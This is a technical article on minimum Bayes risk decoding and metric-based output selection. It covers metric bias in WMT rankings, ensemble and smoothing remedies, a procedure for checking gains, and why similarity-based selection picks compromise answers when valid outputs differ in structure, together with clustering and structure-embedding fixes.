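
Each judge gave much higher scores to its own choices, but the COMET and chrF scores of those choices fell. Each judge also rated the other's choices slightly above greedy decoding, so two judges that agree may share a bias. These judges are small and old, and a 2026 frontier model may be more accurate, but choosing the highest score still tends to select outputs that the judge overrates.

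Interference can change competition rankings. At WMT24, a Tower-v2 system that used MBR decoding with COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

The WMT25 organisers tried to limit this in their automatic ranking by averaging scores from two LLM judges, two metrics that use references and one that does not (*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). They still warned of a bias towards MBR decoding, because trained metrics tend to agree with each other and some teams had used the organisers' judging method as a training reward.

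Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, while human raters placed it considerably lower. They cite this as evidence that the automatic scores were biased, though the gap alone doesn't show what caused the bias.

For English to Egyptian Arabic, averaging the scores ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Gemini 2.5 Pro eighth, which hid a disagreement between the metrics. xCOMET scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher (0.388 to 0.267), but the GPT-4.1 judge scored Gemini 2.5 Pro higher (84.5 to 75.0). Gemini 2.5 Pro was later the best system overall in the human evaluation.

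### Selecting with several metrics

Combining metrics in an ensemble makes an output less likely to win because of one metric's errors. Kovacs and colleagues tried several versions. The simplest ranks all candidates separately by each metric and picks the one with the best average rank. Suppose COMET ranks candidate A first and candidate B third, while BLEURT ranks A 20th and B second. Their average ranks are 10.5 and 2.5, so B wins. Using ranks avoids the need to put the metrics on a common scale.

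The ensemble in the table above combines metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT, YiSi and chrF. Human raters judged it the best method overall, significantly better than greedy decoding, and the best in five of the six language pairs. This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies here because it comes from people.

Yan and colleagues found a similar benefit in training. When they rewarded the model with BLEURT plus either BERTScore or COMET, it stopped repeating the hotel review.

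Ensembles take more computation because every metric has to score the pool. A less demanding version first uses reference-free metrics to keep the 32 highest-scoring of 128 candidates, then applies MBR decoding to those. If the 32 also serve as pseudo-references, each metric makes 1,024 comparisons instead of 16,384.

The other drawback of an ensemble is that it leaves fewer metrics for checking the result. If COMET, BLEURT, MetricX and chrF all help to choose the output, a rise in any of them is weak evidence that the output is better. Leaving out at least one good metric is therefore worthwhile, even if adding it would improve the ensemble slightly.

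### Smoothing the score matrix

Soetedjo and colleagues' own remedy, SVD-MBR, keeps a single metric but smooths its scores. It first standardises the matrix of scores by subtracting the overall mean and dividing by the overall standard deviation, which does not change the ranking. It then uses singular value decomposition to split the matrix into patterns, ordered by strength, and keeps the first $k$:

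$$\hat{\mathbf{M}} = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \sigma_c\,\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

Here $\sigma_c$ is the strength of pattern $c$, $\mathbf{u}_c$ has one number per candidate, and $\mathbf{v}_c$ has one per pseudo-reference. The method averages each row of $\hat{\mathbf{M}}$ and picks the candidate with the highest average, as in ordinary MBR decoding. The idea is that real agreement forms a few strong patterns, while the metric's errors are scattered.

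With $k = 1$, we can work out exactly what this does. Because $\sigma_1\mathbf{u}_1 = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{v}_1$, ranking the candidates by their smoothed averages is the same as ranking them by

$$\sum_j v_j\, m_{ij}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the standardised score and $v_j$ is the entry of $\mathbf{v}_1$ for pseudo-reference $j$, with signs chosen so that the entries have a positive average. In other words, the method gives more weight to pseudo-references that follow the main pattern and less to those with erratic scores.

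Like adding pseudo-references, this can reduce scattered errors but not a bias that affects every comparison, such as higher scores for formal wording. Larger values of $k$ keep more of the original matrix, so they are even less likely to remove it.

The measured effects are small. Compared with ordinary MBR decoding, smoothing with BLEURT as the utility function and $k = 1$ lowered the BLEURT score by 1.0 and raised BLEU by 0.6 and COMET by 0.1. With COMET as the utility function and $k = 2$, smoothing raised COMET by 0.17 and BLEURT by 0.13, and BLEU barely changed. The best $k$ differed between metrics, and Soetedjo and colleagues compared the settings on the same test set they reported results on.

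Smoothing helped least with BLEU. The strongest pattern explained 76.5% of the variance in the COMET scores but only 48.4% in the BLEU scores, so keeping only that pattern discards much more of the variance in the BLEU scores. In one example, the output selected using smoothed BLEU scores was a German question asking whether the customer has to pay "Zölle oder Zölle" ("customs duties or customs duties").

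SVD-MBR takes little extra computation once the matrix exists, since it needs no further metric calls. But without human ratings, it is hard to recommend over an ensemble.

### Grading with a metric that did not choose

The usual advice is to grade the outputs with a different metric. Pombal and colleagues tested this on WMT24 by comparing the Tower-v2 system that used COMET with other systems. The table shows how well each scorer agreed with human raters about which system was better and how clear the difference was, with 1 as perfect agreement:

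| Scorer | All comparisons | Comparisons with the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, also used for selection | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Switching to another neural metric for the check did not help. chrF is less closely related to COMET, but it measured quality much less accurately. A useful check has to be accurate and independent of the metric used for selection, and there may be no single metric that is good enough in both respects.

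Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained network, such as BERTScore and BLEURT, had especially similar scores. They also point out that a rise in several metrics at once does not prove that the metrics are reliable, because they may share an undiscovered flaw.

MintAdjust is Pombal and colleagues' attempt to correct the selection metric's inflated scores. It learns to predict COMET scores from the scores of other metrics, using translations from a system that did not use COMET for selection. It then replaces the inflated scores with its predictions. If a translation has a COMET score of 86, but its scores on the other metrics usually accompany a COMET score of 82, MintAdjust changes the 86 to 82.

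In the main test, MintAdjust was no better than COMET over all comparisons and only slightly better for the strongest systems. A version trained on many systems and using only reference-based metrics as inputs reached 0.866 over all comparisons. That result is promising, but Pombal and colleagues found this combination by trying several on the same test data.

### A checking procedure

Human ratings are the most direct check, but they are expensive, so it makes sense to rule out obvious failures with automatic checks first.

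1. **Set the comparison up in advance.** Put aside inputs that played no part in choosing the metric, the temperature or the number of samples. Choose a sensible baseline, such as greedy decoding or beam search from the same model. A random sample is too easy to beat.
2. **Reserve a metric for checking.** It should not take part in selection, and preferably not share a pretrained network or training data with the metrics that do. If COMET chooses the outputs, xCOMET and CometKiwi are poor checks. An LLM judge is an option if it has not helped to choose or train anything.
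3. **Record the selection metric's score, but don't count it as evidence of quality.** If it fails to rise, there is probably a mistake in the code, such as swapped candidates and pseudo-references.
4. **Compare scores input by input.** Count how often the selection metric rises while the reserved metric falls, and read some of those outputs. An average can hide a large group of worse outputs behind a larger group of better ones.
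5. **Search for known kinds of error.** A program can compare numbers and names with the source, measure length, and flag untranslated text or the same output for unrelated inputs. Someone should look at what it flags, since "3 pm" and "15:00" are the same time. In Amrhein and Sennrich's test, about 3% of all numbers were false alarms of this kind.
6. **Ask people to compare outputs without telling them which method produced which.** Show them the source, randomise the order and have the same person judge both versions. Ask about accuracy and fluency separately, because a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. It saves time to show only the inputs where the two methods chose different outputs, but the final figures should also count the ties.
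7. **Collect enough judgments.** If raters really have no preference, 100 comparisons without ties will still usually give one method anywhere from 40 to 60 wins. With 400 comparisons, the range narrows to about 180 to 220. Having several people judge some of the same pairs shows how far they agree.
8. **Repeat the check with fewer and more samples.** If the selection score keeps rising with a larger pool but human ratings do not, the extra samples are mostly feeding the metric's errors, and the smaller pool is the better choice.

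## Why similarity picks the wrong output when valid answers differ in form or content

MBR decoding can pick a bad output even when every similarity score is accurate. Averaging the scores favours the text most like the pool as a whole. When valid answers come in several distinct kinds, that text may not be a good example of any of them.

### Numbers on a line

Suppose a model produces numbers instead of texts, with 60% of them close to 0 and 40% close to 10. A common utility is minus the squared distance between the number we choose and the right one. The expected squared error of choosing $a$ is then about

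$$0.6\,a^2 + 0.4\,(10-a)^2$$

This is smallest at $a = 4$, the mean of the distribution, where it equals 24. Choosing 0 gives 40 and choosing 10 gives 60. Minimising squared error therefore selects 4, although the model almost never produces a number near 4.

A utility that fades with distance can lead to a different choice:

$$u(h, r) = \exp\left(-\frac{(h-r)^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The parameter $\ell$ sets how slowly the utility fades with distance. With $\ell = 1$, choosing 0 has an expected utility of about 0.6, because 60% of the outcomes are close to it, while choosing 4 has about 0.0002. Eikema and colleagues introduce the problem with a similar picture of two bell curves. But if the utility fades too slowly, as with $\ell = 10$, a number still gets a lot of credit for outcomes in the other group, and the best choice moves back to about 3.7.

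MBR decoding can only return one of its samples, so it can't return the mean, 4, unless the model produced it. With squared error, it returns the sample closest to the mean. If the 60 samples in the larger group scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, this is the highest of the 60, usually about 2.3, and so one of the least typical in that group.

*The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives the standard results. Minimizing expected squared error gives the mean, and minimizing expected absolute error gives the median. Rewarding only exact matches gives the most probable value, as Kumar and Byrne showed for translations. In the example, the median lies inside the group near 0 but well above its centre, because five-sixths of that group must lie below it to make up half of all outcomes. Sosa and colleagues write that these default choices often work well, especially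 when the distribution is symmetric and has a single peak, but the distribution here has two peaks.

The same problem arises in training models to make predictions. *Learning in an Uncertain World* (2016) points out that the average of two well-separated groups falls where there is little probability. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) shows that when two futures are equally likely, a model trained on squared error predicts something in between that matches neither.

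Picking the most probable value isn't always safer than minimising squared error. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) describes a distribution with 99.9% of its probability in one group and 0.1% in another, where the single most probable value lies in the tiny group. Minimising squared error gives a better value, close to the centre of the large group. Similarly, an empty translation can be a model's single most probable output.

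### A compromise between an email and a list

Eikema and colleagues also give a text example, in which a customer complains that a new Wi-Fi router drops the connection every hour. The prompt tells a customer-service model to reply with either troubleshooting steps or a draft email requesting a warranty replacement, but not both. Of the six samples, three are emails, two are lists of steps, and one is a compromise that suggests three fixes and then adds a line the customer could send to the store.

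Of the six outputs, MBR decoding with BLEURT chose the compromise, the only one that breaks the instruction. BLEURT can't detect the violation because it never receives the prompt.

Some made-up scores show how a compromise can win. Suppose two texts in the same format have a similarity of 0.8, an email and a list have 0.3, and the compromise has 0.6 with every other text. Leaving out each text's comparison with itself, the averages are:

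| Candidate | vs emails | vs lists | vs compromise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each email | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Each list | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| Compromise | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | – | 0.60 |

The compromise gets the highest overall score even though it isn't very similar to any of the other outputs. An email scores lower overall because its low scores against the lists offset its high scores against the other emails.

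For a large pool with few compromises, we can write down the general condition. Let $p$ be the share of samples in the larger format, $w$ the similarity of two texts within a format, $x$ the similarity across formats and $c$ the similarity of the compromise to everything else. The compromise wins if

$$c > p\,w + (1-p)\,x$$

The right-hand side is the average score of a text in the larger format. With $w = 0.8$ and $x = 0.3$, the compromise needs the following similarity to win:

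| Share of the larger format | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity the compromise must exceed | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

In a large pool, a compromise that scores 0.6 is therefore chosen as long as the more common format makes up less than 60% of the samples. In the pool of six, three samples are emails, and each email is compared with two other emails and two lists.

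With more formats, a compromise wins more easily. If four formats are equally common and equally unlike one another, each has a 25% share, and the compromise needs a similarity of only 0.425, though it would have to resemble all four.

Drawing more samples can make the problem worse. If 1% of a model's outputs are compromises, a pool of 6 has a 6% chance of containing at least one, a pool of 32 has a 28% chance and a pool of 256 has a 92% chance. A larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent output in translation, but when valid answers differ in form or content, it is also more likely to contain a compromise that scores higher than all the good outputs.

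Models do produce such mixtures. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked each of 15 models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. Of the 750 responses, 132 offered several metaphors to choose from instead of one. These came mainly from five models, so a pool of outputs may contain many mixtures or none, depending on the model.

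### Why a text in the middle scores so well

On some metrics, a text in the middle scores even higher than 0.6, although a similarity of 0.6 to everything may already seem high for a text that is only half an email.

SentBERT, which compares two texts by the cosine between their vectors, is one example. If the vectors have length 1, their squared distance is

$$\|\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{r}\|^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathbf{h}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$$

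The last term contains the cosine, so the text with the highest average cosine also has the lowest average squared distance. The result for numbers on a line therefore holds exactly here too, and MBR decoding picks the text whose vector is closest to the mean of all the vectors.

Suppose all emails have one vector, all lists have another, and the cosine between the two is 0.3. A text exactly halfway between them has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+0.3)/2}$, or about 0.81, with both. In an evenly split pool, an email or a list has an average cosine of only (1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.65, so the halfway text scores much higher.

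BERTScore compares tokens, but it can also favour a mixture. In a hypothetical example, the mixture is a complete email followed by a complete list of the same length, and a token's best match has a similarity of 0.8 if the other text contains the same format and 0.3 if it doesn't. Against an email, the mixture has a precision of (0.8 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.55, because the list half matches poorly. Its recall is 0.8, because every token in the email has a good match in the mixture. The F1 score is about 0.65, and it is the same against a list. A pure email scores 0.8 against emails and 0.3 against lists, so the mixture has the higher average score until emails make up about 70% of the pool.

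Rescaling BERTScore doesn't help, since it leaves the ranking unchanged. Squaring the scores in the six-text example does change the ranking, because squaring lowers medium scores by a larger proportion than high ones. Each email then averages 0.364 and the compromise 0.360, so an email narrowly ranks first.

Choi and Li (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *ModeX* by treating a text's total similarity to the other samples as an estimate of how densely the samples are packed around it. When the samples form one group of similar texts, the text with the highest total should be typical, but Choi and Li warn that when there are several groups, selection can pick an incoherent "average" from the sparse region between them. Their proof assumes that texts from different groups have almost no similarity, which is doubtful in practice because two replies to the same customer usually share at least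 some words and content.

### Choosing the wrong email without a compromise

A pool without a compromise can still produce a poor choice. Suppose 60% of the samples are emails. Email A scores 0.80 on average against the other emails and 0.30 against the lists. Email B scores 0.78 and 0.40. Their averages over the whole pool are:

- Email A: 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.600
- Email B: 0.6 × 0.78 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.628

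Email A would score highest if we compared only emails, but B scores highest in the mixed pool because it looks more like a list. For example, B might spell out every fix the customer has already tried. With these scores, B stays ahead until emails make up more than 83% of the pool.

This failure is harder to notice, because B is a perfectly good email and nobody sees A. The loss in any single case may also be small. Eikema and colleagues give several examples from their experiments with BERTScore:

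- One speaker is angry about relatives who turned up unannounced. Comparing only angry replies gives one that calls the visit "totally disrespectful" and ends "I'm furious!". Comparing all replies, including happy and sad ones, gives a milder one from a speaker who is "really frustrated".
- A user asks for an explanation of gravity. The best list, judged against other lists, introduces a set of key points under short headings. The choice from the whole pool has two bullet points written as full sentences, with ordinary prose before and after them.
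- A user asks for the prime factorisation of 22. The best one-sentence answer is "The prime factorization of 22 is 2 * 11." The choice from the whole pool adds that 22 is therefore not a prime number.

In the first two examples, the output chosen from the whole pool represents its kind less clearly. In the third, the difference hardly matters.

MBR decoding can also choose an output from a smaller group over one from a larger group because the smaller group's members are more alike. Suppose 60% of the sampled replies in a conversation are questions about different things, with an average similarity of 0.4 to one another. The other 40% are versions of "Sounds good!", with an average similarity of 0.9. If the similarity between a question and a "Sounds good!" is 0.3, the average similarity to all samples is 0.36 for a question and 0.54 for a "Sounds good!". MBR decoding therefore picks the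 bland reply, even though most samples are questions. This could be a serious problem in dialogue, where stock phrases resemble one another more than specific replies do.

### Differences in format, intent and facts

The harm depends on how the groups of outputs differ. Differences in format are often the least serious. A paragraph that ends in a short list may be a good answer, unless the user or a program needs a particular format. For example, a program that expects a table can't use a file that is half table and half prose.

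Replies with different intents are harder to blend. A reply that is part question, part request and part promise can be evasive or confusing.

Samples can also differ because they are based on different interpretations of the user's request. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give the example of a user who asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. A database query can only apply it one way or the other, so there is no sensible query in between.

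Similarity metrics have a further weakness here, because the two queries differ only by one pair of brackets. BERTScore would probably rate them almost as similar as two queries with the same meaning. The scores would then barely distinguish the two groups, and small differences in wording could decide which reading is selected.

Sometimes the best response to an ambiguous request is to ask what the user means. MBR decoding will rarely select a clarifying question, because few samples contain one, and a lone question in a pool of answers has a low average similarity to the other samples. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models typically gave an answer in more than 95% of cases and seldom asked for clarification.

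When samples differ on a fact, usually at most one group is right. Suppose the opening year of a bridge is 1931 in half of the samples and 1937 in the other half. Another sample with 1934 would contradict them all but differ from each by only one token, so a text metric may score it almost as high. Even if MBR decoding picks a good member of the larger group, that group may be wrong. Choi and Li acknowledge that their own method could reinforce an error that most samples share.

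### When a middle answer is what one wants

Sometimes the compromise is the best choice. If a drive takes 30 minutes on most days and 50 in heavy traffic, "about 40 minutes" is a useful answer, even though the drive rarely takes exactly 40. Small errors matter little here and large ones matter more, so a utility based on squared error is reasonable.

A factual answer can cover several possibilities without mixing them up. "In the 1930s" is true whether the bridge opened in 1931 or 1937, and "either 1931 or 1937" gives both possible years. Eikema and colleagues accept that an answer between the groups may be appropriate in such cases.

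An answer can also cover several readings of a question. Saparina and Lapata train a model to list up to five readings, each with its own answer. They prefer this to a single long answer that covers every reading, because such an answer can be wordy and hard for a program to use. For questions with more than five readings, they suggest that asking the user may be better.

The error in the router example comes from the similarity scores, not the selection rule. Under decision theory, the compromise is the right choice if it really is 60% as good as the ideal reply, both for a customer who needs an email and for one who needs a list of steps. But a customer who needs an email to send can't do much with one line of it. If we value the compromise at 0.2 for every customer and the wrong format at 0, the compromise averages 0.2. In a pool where 60% of the samples are emails, a good email averages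 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and is chosen instead.

Similarity to a good answer often works as a measure of quality in translation, because a text that differs greatly from a correct translation is usually wrong. It can fail in open-ended tasks, where a text may be very different from a good answer and equally good, or fairly similar to several good answers and worse than all of them.

### How often the choice is not the best of its kind

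To measure the problem, Eikema and colleagues built pools in which they knew the latent structure of every text. They studied three types of structure:

- **Dialogue act:** giving information, asking a question, making a request or suggestion, and committing to do something.
- **Emotion:** happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust.
- **Response structure:** a single sentence, a paragraph, a list and a table.

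Eikema and colleagues took 1,000 conversations for dialogue acts, another 1,000 for emotions and 1,000 instructions for response structures. For each one, they prompted OLMo 2 13B, an open language model, to write 25 responses of every kind, so each instruction has 25 single sentences, 25 paragraphs, 25 lists and 25 tables. This produced 350,000 texts in 3,000 pools, one per conversation or instruction. They then treated each pool as if it were a set of ordinary samples from one model.

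Their main measure is cluster optimality. For each input $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the text that MBR decoding chooses from the whole pool. If that text is a list, $\hat{y}_i^{(s)}$ is the text that MBR decoding would choose by comparing only the lists. Cluster optimality is the share of inputs for which the two are the same:

$$\mathrm{CO} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_i^{(s)}\big]$$

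where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of inputs. A text picked at random would be the best of its 25 in 4% of cases.

The second measure, cluster-optimal rank correlation, uses the whole ranking. It ranks the texts of one structure twice, by their average similarity to the whole pool and by their average similarity to texts of the same structure. It then computes Spearman's correlation $\rho$ between the two rankings and averages it over the inputs:

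$$\mathrm{CORC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}} \rho\big(R_i, R_i^{(s)}\big)$$

Spearman's correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If three texts are ranked 1, 2, 3 in one and 1, 3, 2 in the other, the correlation is 0.5.

| Measure | Utility | Dialogue act | Emotion | Response structure | Average |
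|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster optimality | BERTScore | 37% | 33% | 39% | 36.3% |
| Cluster optimality | BLEURT | 41% | 51% | 53% | 48.3% |
| Rank correlation | BERTScore | 0.081 | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| Rank correlation | BLEURT | 0.144 | 0.155 | 0.123 | 0.141 |

BERTScore and BLEURT usually missed the text that would have won within its own group. Still, BERTScore found it about nine times as often as a random pick would, and BLEURT about twelve times as often.

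The percentages are less precise than the size of the dataset suggests. Eikema and colleagues set aside 100 inputs of each type for testing, and the results for each type are whole percentages, so they probably come from those inputs. If so, each has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. BLEURT's average lead looks real, but its four-point lead on dialogue acts could easily be due to chance.

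The two measures are also hard to reconcile. If the scores of 25 texts are roughly normally distributed, agreement on the winner 36% of the time should correspond to a correlation of around 0.7, far above 0.08. Perhaps the rankings covered more than one group of texts. Cluster optimality is easier to interpret.

### What the experiment leaves open

BERTScore chose both texts in each comparison, once using the whole pool and once using part of it, and nobody judged whether the cluster-optimal texts were better. A cluster optimality of 36% therefore doesn't mean that 64% of the outputs were bad. Some of the misses were as harmless as the extra clause about 22, and some may have been second-best by a tiny margin.

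Some disagreement would occur even if all the lists had the same structure, because the choice of best list depends on comparisons with only 24 others. To find out how much, one could divide 100 lists at random into four groups of 25 and compute the same measure. Eikema and colleagues report no such control, so we don't know what score a pool with only one kind of answer would get.

The idea that an output should be the best of its kind depends on Eikema and colleagues' assumption that a speaker first chooses a structure, such as a question, and then the words. This is plausible for dialogue acts but less convincing for emotions, since people can be sad and angry at once, and a reply that expresses both isn't necessarily a failed attempt to express one of them.

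The biggest uncertainty is how well the pools represent real samples. Each kind of text had its own prompt and exactly 25 samples, so only 24 of a text's 99 comparisons are with its own kind in a pool of four kinds, and only 24 of 149 in a pool of six emotions. This makes it hard for a text to be chosen because it resembles others of its kind. A real model might produce 90 paragraphs and 10 lists, which would give the best paragraph a much better chance of being chosen.

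But the pools were also easier than real ones in one respect, because each prompt asked for one kind of text and so probably produced few deliberate compromises. The experiment mainly measures how often an atypical member of a group wins, and gives little evidence of how often a mixture beats every proper answer.

Evidence on natural samples is mixed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. For 79% of model-request pairs, the responses had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, which suggests that one model's answers vary little. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, 80.5% of the metaphors about time compared it to a river. When one idea is that common, a compromise between different answers would be unlikely to be chosen.

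However, two answers can have a high similarity score without sharing an idea. When two responses to the same request expressed different ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues found that their median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. A pool of answers can therefore have high similarity scores and still contain several kinds of answer. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so other requests may produce a more even mix.

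Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a real model might put most of its probability on one dialogue act even where people would vary. They also tested adjusted utility functions on ordinary instructions and found no clear trend towards larger gains when the samples varied more in structure. We would expect such a trend if mixed structures were the main cause of bad choices, although their measure of variety may have been too crude to reveal it.

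These experiments did not include COMET. The condition under which a compromise output wins applies to any utility function, so COMET could fail in the same way, but how often is unknown. COMET is also a less natural choice for these tasks because a conversation has no source text to translate.

### Spotting the problem in a pool

The matrix of scores can reveal a compromise. In the six-text example, an email's scores range from 0.3 to 0.8, but the compromise scores 0.6 against every other text. The winner is worth reading closely if its scores are unusually even and other candidates have a mix of high and low scores.

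The scores may not reflect a difference like the one between the two database queries, so it also helps to sort the samples for a few dozen inputs by hand, using categories such as lists and paragraphs, or questions and statements. If one kind makes up nearly all of each pool, mixed structures are unlikely to matter much. If no kind dominates, one can run MBR decoding again within each group and compare the outputs it selects with the original choice. This needs no new metric calls, because the scores are already in the matrix. If raters who don't know how each output was selected prefer the ones chosen within groups, averaging over the whole pool is probably leading to worse choices.

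## Changing the utility function so that only like answers are compared

In a pool that mixes emails and lists, an email's average score is lower because it is also compared with lists, which it doesn't resemble. One remedy keeps the MBR rule but changes the utility function so that a candidate's score depends mainly on samples of its own kind. Eikema and colleagues propose three ways to do this: ignoring low scores, sorting the samples into clusters, and weighting each comparison by how similar the two texts are in structure.

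### Ignoring low scores

The cut-off replaces every score below a threshold $\tau$ with 0:

$$u_{\text{cut}}(h, r) = \begin{cases} u(h, r) & \text{if } u(h, r) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Texts of different kinds usually get low scores against each other, so most of those comparisons no longer count. A candidate then needs many close neighbours to be chosen, much as in the number-line example when utility fell quickly with distance.

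In the router example, with three emails, two lists and one compromise, the similarity was 0.8 within a format, 0.3 across formats and 0.6 for the compromise. With a cut-off of 0.7, the averages are:

- Each email: (0.8 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.32
- Each list: 0.8 / 5 = 0.16
- Compromise: 0

An email now wins, whereas the compromise won before with 0.60. But this depends on where the cut-off is set. A cut-off of 0.5 would lower the emails from 0.56 to 0.44 and leave the compromise at 0.60, so the compromise would win by more than without a cut-off. A cut-off above 0.8 would reduce every score to 0, so the scores could not be used to choose an output.

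Eikema and colleagues tried 50 thresholds for each metric. They took the ten with the highest cluster optimality on their training pools and kept the one that did best on separate validation pools. The chosen thresholds were 0.512 for BLEURT and 0.918 for BERTScore, whose raw scores fall in a narrow band. They also tried measuring the threshold from the highest score in the pool, replacing low scores with −1, and leaving low scores out of the average. Using a fixed threshold and replacing scores below it with zero worked best.

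With zeros, the size of a group still affects the average scores. If the low scores were left out of the average instead, the emails and the lists would all average 0.8, and the larger number of emails would no longer matter.

The cut-off is the easiest of the three methods to add, because it needs only the scores that MBR decoding has already computed. But a low score can have several causes, so two lists about different fixes may score below the threshold even though they have the same format. The method also has to use one threshold for every prompt.

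### Choosing within the largest cluster

Clustering separates the kinds of answer before any comparison takes place. It has four steps:

1. Turn each sample into a vector with a sentence encoder, a network that gives similar texts similar vectors.
2. Divide the vectors into clusters.
3. Keep the cluster with the most samples, $C^\star$.
4. Run ordinary MBR decoding inside it:

$$\hat{h} = \underset{h \in C^\star}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{|C^\star|} \sum_{r \in C^\star} u(h, r)$$

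An off-the-shelf encoder's embeddings mostly reflect topic, which all the samples share, so Eikema and colleagues trained theirs further to recognise structure. Each training example had three texts, two that shared a structure and one that didn't. Training moved the embeddings of the matching pair closer together than those of the mismatched pair.

The k-means algorithm then divides the vectors into $k$ clusters. The method tries every $k$ from 2 to 6 and keeps the one with the best silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. For a text with average distance $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other cluster, the silhouette is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$. Distances of 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.75, which indicates clear separation. If the best score is below a tuned threshold, the method treats the pool as one cluster and does ordinary MBR decoding.

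In the router example, the three emails form the largest cluster, so one of them wins. An email would also win if k-means grouped the compromise with the emails, because each email would average (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.73 and the compromise only 0.60. But if k-means grouped the compromise with the lists, there would be two clusters of three, and the choice of format would depend on how the program breaks ties.

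### Weighting each comparison by structure

Structure embeddings use the same trained encoder but draw no boundaries. They multiply each score by the similarity of the two texts' structure vectors:

$$u_{\text{emb}}(h, r) = u(h, r) \cdot s(h, r)$$

Here $s(h, r)$ is the cosine between the two vectors, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose it is 1 within a format, 0.2 between an email and a list, and 0.6 between the compromise and anything else. The averages for the six replies are then:

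- Each email: (2 × 0.8 × 1 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6) / 5 ≈ 0.42
- Each list: (0.8 × 1 + 3 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6) / 5 ≈ 0.27
- Compromise: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

An email wins again, as one did when Eikema and colleagues applied this method to the real replies with BLEURT. But if the encoder gave the compromise a structural similarity above about 0.72 to the other texts, the compromise would win.

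Eikema and colleagues found that setting low values of $s$ to 0 improved cluster optimality considerably. The best threshold was 0.918, coincidentally the same as for BERTScore. With a threshold this strict, structure embeddings behave much like clustering, except that each text has its own set of neighbours. The argument for using structure embeddings is that an encoder's mistake about one text changes only a few weights, whereas a clustering mistake can remove a good candidate.

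Neither method adds much computation. A pool of 30 samples needs 30 runs of a small encoder, in addition to the 435 pairs that BERTScore has to compare. The main difficulty is getting the labelled examples needed to train the encoder.

Eikema and colleagues also tried to make the metrics themselves sensitive to structure. They trained BERTScore's underlying network on the same kind of triplets, and trained BLEURT to give pairs with different structures a score of 0 or −1. Both performed poorly at every setting, and the reason is unclear.

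### When the three methods disagree

All three methods choose an email in the router example, but they can disagree when one group is tighter than another. In the earlier dialogue example, 60% of the replies were questions (similarity 0.4 to one another), 40% were versions of "Sounds good!" (0.9), and the similarity between the two kinds was 0.3. If every pair has its group's average similarity, the scores are:

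| Method | A question | "Sounds good!" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MBR | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Cut-off at 0.7 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Structure embeddings, weights 1 and 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Clustering | 0.40 | Not considered |

Only clustering picks a question, because it counts the samples in each group before comparing their similarity. The cut-off makes a question even less likely to be picked, because it removes the comparisons between questions. Clustering therefore seems the better choice for dialogue, where stock phrases are a risk, provided that the encoder can tell a question from an agreement.

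### Results on pools with known structure

The first test used the pools described in the previous section. Eikema and colleagues trained and tuned the methods on 800 inputs for each type of structure, validated them on 100 and tested them on another 100. The gains over ordinary MBR decoding, averaged over dialogue acts, emotions and response structures, were:

| Method | Cluster optimality, BERTScore | Cluster optimality, BLEURT | Rank correlation, BERTScore | Rank correlation, BLEURT |
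|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | +11.7 points | +5.6 points | +0.091 | +0.002 |
| Clustering | +37.3 points | +27.7 points | +0.382 | +0.320 |
| Structure embeddings | +38.7 points | +29.3 points | +0.354 | +0.287 |

With structure embeddings, average cluster optimality rose from 36.3% to 75.0% for BERTScore and from 48.3% to 77.6% for BLEURT. The best result for response structure was 98%, presumably because a table is easy to distinguish from a paragraph.

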